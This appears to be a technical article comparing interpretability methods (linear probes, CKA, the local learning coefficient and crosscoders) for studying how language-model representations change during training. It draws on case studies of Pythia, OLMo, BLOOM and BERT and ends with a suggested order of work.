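If a layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights rotate back, the outputs stay the same. CKA and SVCCA are invariant to rotation, and the LLC is invariant to any smooth, reversible change of the weights that preserves the loss. The next layer can also compensate for stretched activations, but stretching can lower CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two linear autoencoders trained from independent random weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, even on the same data, because the task does not determine which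 of many equivalent representations a network reaches.

If the network doesn't use a property, the weights that encode it can vary without affecting the loss, so the LLC need not change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found high decodability and high CKA together, though it compared prompts instead of checkpoints. Across 14 language models, probes identified the kind of instruction placed before a text with an average accuracy of 97.8%, where chance was 21%. CKA between the conditions ranged from 0.88 to 1. It stayed near 1 for safety instructions, and the paper concludes that models encode these instructions without acting on them deeply. But CKA can stay near 1 when a low-variance direction changes, and such a direction can still affect the output.

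Whether a model seems to use a property also depends on the test. The OLMo model correctly named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when Rubin and colleagues added their vector at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time when they added it at layer 6.

Of the four methods, only the LLC measures simplicity. The others respond to a simplification only if it also changes the activations.

A linear probe can miss a nonlinear property, as the four words illustrate. Suppose "cat" is at (−1, −1), "dog" at (−1, 1), "cats" at (1, −1) and "dogs" at (1, 1), and the property holds only for "cat" and "dogs". No straight line separates these two words from the other two, so a linear probe classifies at most three words correctly, even though the product of the two activations separates the pairs.

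A linear probe can also succeed when the network has no simple linear representation of the property. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a wide enough layer of random features makes almost any smoothly varying property linearly decodable. The paper recommends also testing how well the property predicts the activations and whether the probe still works under other conditions.

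### Verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

In a study published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Bayazit and colleagues combined task accuracy, activation similarity, crosscoders and the estimated effects of removing features. They studied three models with about one billion parameters each, choosing Pythia for its many early checkpoints, OLMo for its long training, and BLOOM because it is multilingual.

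To find checkpoints where something had changed, they first measured accuracy on subject–verb agreement and, for every pair of checkpoints, the cosine similarity of the middle layer's activations on the test sentences. Cosine similarity is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way. Unlike CKA, it compares each neuron with itself across checkpoints, so a rotation of the activations would look like a change.

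| Model | Chosen checkpoints, in training tokens | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% by 4 billion, then stayed level |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion, but activations kept changing |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumped by 6 billion and levelled off after 55 billion, but activations kept changing |

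A smaller bend in Pythia's accuracy curve at 1 billion tokens suggests the model learned irregular plurals, such as "octopi", before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

Bayazit and colleagues then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three of these checkpoints at a time, using three seeds. To check the crosscoder's reconstruction, they put it in place of the layer's real output and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 for Pythia's checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so the crosscoder seems to leave out a considerable part of what the final model uses.

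A decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present, but not whether it helps the model choose the verb. For a sentence beginning $x$, such as "The octopi", Bayazit and colleagues measured the model's preference for the wrong verb:

$$m(x)=\ln p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\ln p(\text{right}\mid x)$$

A feature's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. If removing a feature raises $m$ from −2.0 to −1.5, its indirect effect is 0.5, and the feature supports the right verb. A negative effect means it supports the wrong one. Like Ge and colleagues, the researchers estimated the effects from averaged derivatives. They took the derivatives at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation.

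The relative indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is its share of the total over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

Indirect effects of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 give relative effects of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The measure discards overall size and sign, so effects of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10 would give the same result, as would −0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Relative effects are therefore best read alongside the original effects, which the researchers used to select the most important features.

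These are some of the features from Pythia-1B, with their relative effects at each checkpoint:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
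| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular tokens mattered most early on, and features for broader grammatical groups mattered more later. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, the most important were mainly shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Many others mattered at only one checkpoint, although accuracy was about the same at both. The researchers wrote the feature descriptions themselves, but they did so without seeing the relative effects, which made it harder to read the expected trend into the features.

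In BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language, and later ones were more often shared. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, the overlap among each language's ten most important features grew, especially for languages in Latin script, while accuracy stayed similar. The features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

To validate the measure, Bayazit and colleagues removed the top ten features one by one and measured the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with relative indirect effects and 0.787 with relative decoder norms. In OLMo, the correlations were 0.952 and 0.843, though decoder norms did slightly better between 4 and 33 billion tokens. The estimates agree well with actual removals, but this is not independent evidence that the model relies on these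 features, because the estimates approximate removal.

These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can split one lasting feature into two that each seem to exist at a single checkpoint. Each of the two would then have an effect only at its own checkpoint, so relative indirect effects would also make them look specific to that checkpoint. Some of the features that mattered at only one checkpoint may be parts of a lasting feature that was split this way.

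### Syntax and complexity in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, an earlier study presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, paired a labelled measure of syntax with label-free measures of complexity. The researchers trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words in a text, with three random seeds.

Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". To measure this, the researchers chose the best head for each grammatical relation and calculated how often its attention picked out the correct word in annotated newspaper text. They also measured accuracy on a grammar test and the activations' intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions they really occupy.

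They dated a sudden change in a curve $f$ by finding the step $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

If accuracy is 0.55, 0.56 and 0.70 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13.

The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The syntactic attention score jumped at the start of this drop, and grammar accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop. Intrinsic dimension fell for most of training but rose between these two events. A researcher with only the intrinsic dimension curve could have found this window but would not have known that it involved syntax.

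The researchers then changed how the attention heads developed by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

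Suppression made the model worse in general and lowered its grammar accuracy. The damage seems to involve syntax and not only general performance, because the model with encouraged attention had an even higher loss but no fall in grammar accuracy. However, the penalty may also have blocked other uses of attention between the same words.

This experiment tests whether a structure matters for learning, while removing a head from a finished model tests only whether that model works without it. The benefit of brief suppression was small and was no longer significant in longer runs. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the suppression during another sudden change.

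### Studies with several methods

No published study seems to have used probes, CKA or SVCCA, the LLC and crosscoders on the same checkpoints. Billa comes closest, using probes, the LLC, curvature and RankMe (the effective rank of the activations) on small transformers that learned eight tasks. Billa estimated the LLC only for the smallest model, which has 405,000 parameters.

In that model, RankMe reached its minimum before the model learned the task in all eight hard cases, while the LLC showed no distinct event beforehand. Billa concludes that RankMe can give early warning of a new capability. But the minimum came within the first 1,000 steps for every task, so it would precede any skill the model learned later. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe on a set of logic puzzles reached its minimum at step 32, while accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000. RankMe also did not predict the order in which the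 models learned the hard tasks.

The comparison may also put the LLC at a disadvantage. Billa used a localisation strength of 10,000, far above the values Lau and colleagues advise for difficult chains, so the estimates may hardly reflect the loss.

Billa's finding that probes succeed before models do also needs a qualification, because the probes had to predict only single characters while the models had to get the whole answer right. A model that gets each character right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets only 51% of three-character answers right. This difference can't explain the whole gap. On one five-digit copying task, the probe was right 81% of the time, which would correspond to about 35% of whole answers, but the model got none right.

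Other studies combine fewer of the methods. Ge and colleagues checked crosscoder norms with probes, and He and colleagues used both methods on unembedding weights. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tracked probes for city coordinates through training but used CKA to compare different models. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) combined benchmarks with predictions of brain activity and reversed probing, which predicts a network's activations from the answers.

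Carroll and colleagues based their main argument on the LLC of fully trained models, but they also estimated the LLC throughout training. When the list of hidden vectors was long, the later part of the LLC curve followed the curve for the model that always received new vectors.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each combination of layer and epoch. To follow a feature to another layer or epoch, they tested whether its original encoder still worked there, looked for its best match in the other dictionary, and kept the higher of the two scores. Features in deeper layers became stable earlier than those in shallow ones, the opposite of the order found with CKA in Pythia. The models and measures differ too much for this to be a direct contradiction. Choosing the best match among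 many features also raises the score expected by chance.

### What each method costs

Assume a run with 30 checkpoints and 24 layers, and ten properties to probe. Thirty checkpoints form 435 pairs.

| Method | Whole run | One more checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Refit probes | 7,200 probes | 240 probes |
| CKA | 10,440 values | 720 values |
| LLC | 30 sampling runs | 1 sampling run |
| Crosscoder | One per layer studied | Retrain every crosscoder |

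These counts can't be compared directly. All the CKA values come from 30 sets of forward passes, one per checkpoint, and probes can use the same activations if the inputs are the same. With 10,000 inputs, 2,048 neurons per layer and two bytes per activation, the stored activations take up about 29 gigabytes. Probes also need labels for each property, and adding a control task for each property would double the number of probes to 14,400.

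Estimating the LLC once per checkpoint would take only 30 sampling runs, but at the 500 gradient steps per estimate that Billa used, those runs would total 15,000 steps, and larger models may need longer runs. Measuring every attention head separately, with 16 heads per layer, would take 11,520 runs.

For their one-billion-parameter models, Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on one A100 graphics processor takes about 6 hours with two checkpoints and 12 hours with three. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of checkpoints, 30 checkpoints would take around 120 hours for one layer, and they might not fit in memory. So it makes sense to use CKA on all the layers and train a crosscoder only where the representations seem to have changed.

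### A defensible order of work

The following order works well for a researcher who doesn't know what the network will learn. The example is verb agreement in Pythia-1B.

1. Locate the change. Measure performance, CKA and, if affordable, the LLC at many checkpoints. The jump in agreement accuracy falls roughly between steps 64 and 2,000, a range with six public checkpoints.
2. Name it. Train a crosscoder on checkpoints from before, during and after the change, and read the passages that activate the features most. One feature might seem to detect plural nouns for people.
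3. Test the name with a probe. Label new sentences for that property and refit a probe at every checkpoint, including the untrained one.
4. Test use by ablation. Remove the feature on sentences that played no part in selecting it, and compare the damage with that from removing random features.
5. Repeat over seeds. Check whether the same property appears at about the same time in other runs.

A researcher who already has a property in mind can start with probes. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), for example, studied transformers whose task required particular hidden variables. Probes trained at each depth and training step showed that the variables became linearly decodable at the learning stages that required them.

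It helps to use several measures of performance in the first step, because a change that is obvious in one can be invisible in another. Barez and colleagues describe methods that follow the loss on individual tokens, or that fit a statistical model to many training metrics at once to divide a run into phases. They also point out that a sharp change in performance need not have a sharp cause inside the network, since many attention heads can develop gradually and together produce a jump.

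The probe is a useful test only if it could fail. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) describes probes that could not fail. The researchers probed for properties, such as which table a cell came from, in a network that processes database tables. Accuracy was already close to its maximum in the untrained network, and training added less than 0.014. These properties were present in the input or easy to derive from it, and the network's residual connections carried them to later layers. A property that the network has to compute from other cells would be a better choice.

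For properties of text, another useful baseline is a classifier whose only input is which words occur. Reblitz-Richardson required the probe for context-dependent moral meaning to beat such a classifier by at least 10 percentage points at each checkpoint.

The result of the fourth step depends on what you remove. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features chosen partly by how they activated changed the model's answer in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features whose directions were closest to the probe's. The features most similar to a successful probe may therefore be the wrong ones to test.

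Showing that the feature's formation caused the capability to develop requires an intervention in training, like the penalty on BERT's attention. An ablation at one checkpoint is not enough. Barez and colleagues describe how the induction-head researchers modified a transformer so that the circuit could form in one layer instead of two. One-layer models then developed an in-context learning ability that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. Researchers can use less compute by starting several continuations from one checkpoint and changing a single factor in each.

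The available models limit replication across seeds more than any other step. The additional seeds from van der Wal and colleagues only cover models up to 410 million parameters, so the example would have to use a smaller Pythia model. Their probe results for linguistic properties changed in similar ways during training across seeds. A replication should look for the same property and timing, since the same feature can have a different direction or index in each seed.

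### When the methods disagree

As the low-variance example showed, a probe and CKA can give different results that are both correct. If the probe's accuracy rises while CKA stays near 1, comparing the probe with its baselines shows whether training added the information, and ablation shows whether the model uses it. If CKA falls while the probe's accuracy stays level, a crosscoder or more probes may show how the representation was reorganised.

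A change that appears only in the LLC is harder to interpret. The network may have simplified in a way that left its activations almost unchanged, but the change could also be sampling error or the kind of drift seen in toy networks with no transition. The researcher should first repeat the estimate with other settings and seeds. If the change remains, they can conclude only that the loss landscape changed, and they need another measurement to find out how.

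Suppose a crosscoder feature appears at step 10,000, but a refit probe detects the same property at step 2,000. Because crosscoders can split features or miss weak ones, the probe better indicates when the property became decodable, as long as the probe's labels match what the feature responds to. If the crosscoder has a feature that the probe cannot predict, the first thing to check is whether the feature's description is wrong.

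Disagreement between a probe and the model's output can show where in the network to look. In *Represented but misread*, probes transferred well between base and post-trained models at the positions of the text being judged, but the models' answers about authorship had changed. To find out why, the researchers copied activations from one version to the other at the positions after the text. From the middle layers onwards, this carried over the change in the answers. Post-training had mainly changed how the model read out information it already had.

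When a probe succeeds but ablating the information it reads doesn't change the model's output, the next step is to refit the probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe still succeeds, the ablation was incomplete and gives little evidence about whether the model uses that information. If the new probe's accuracy falls to the baseline, the model probably doesn't need that layer's linearly decodable information for the task.
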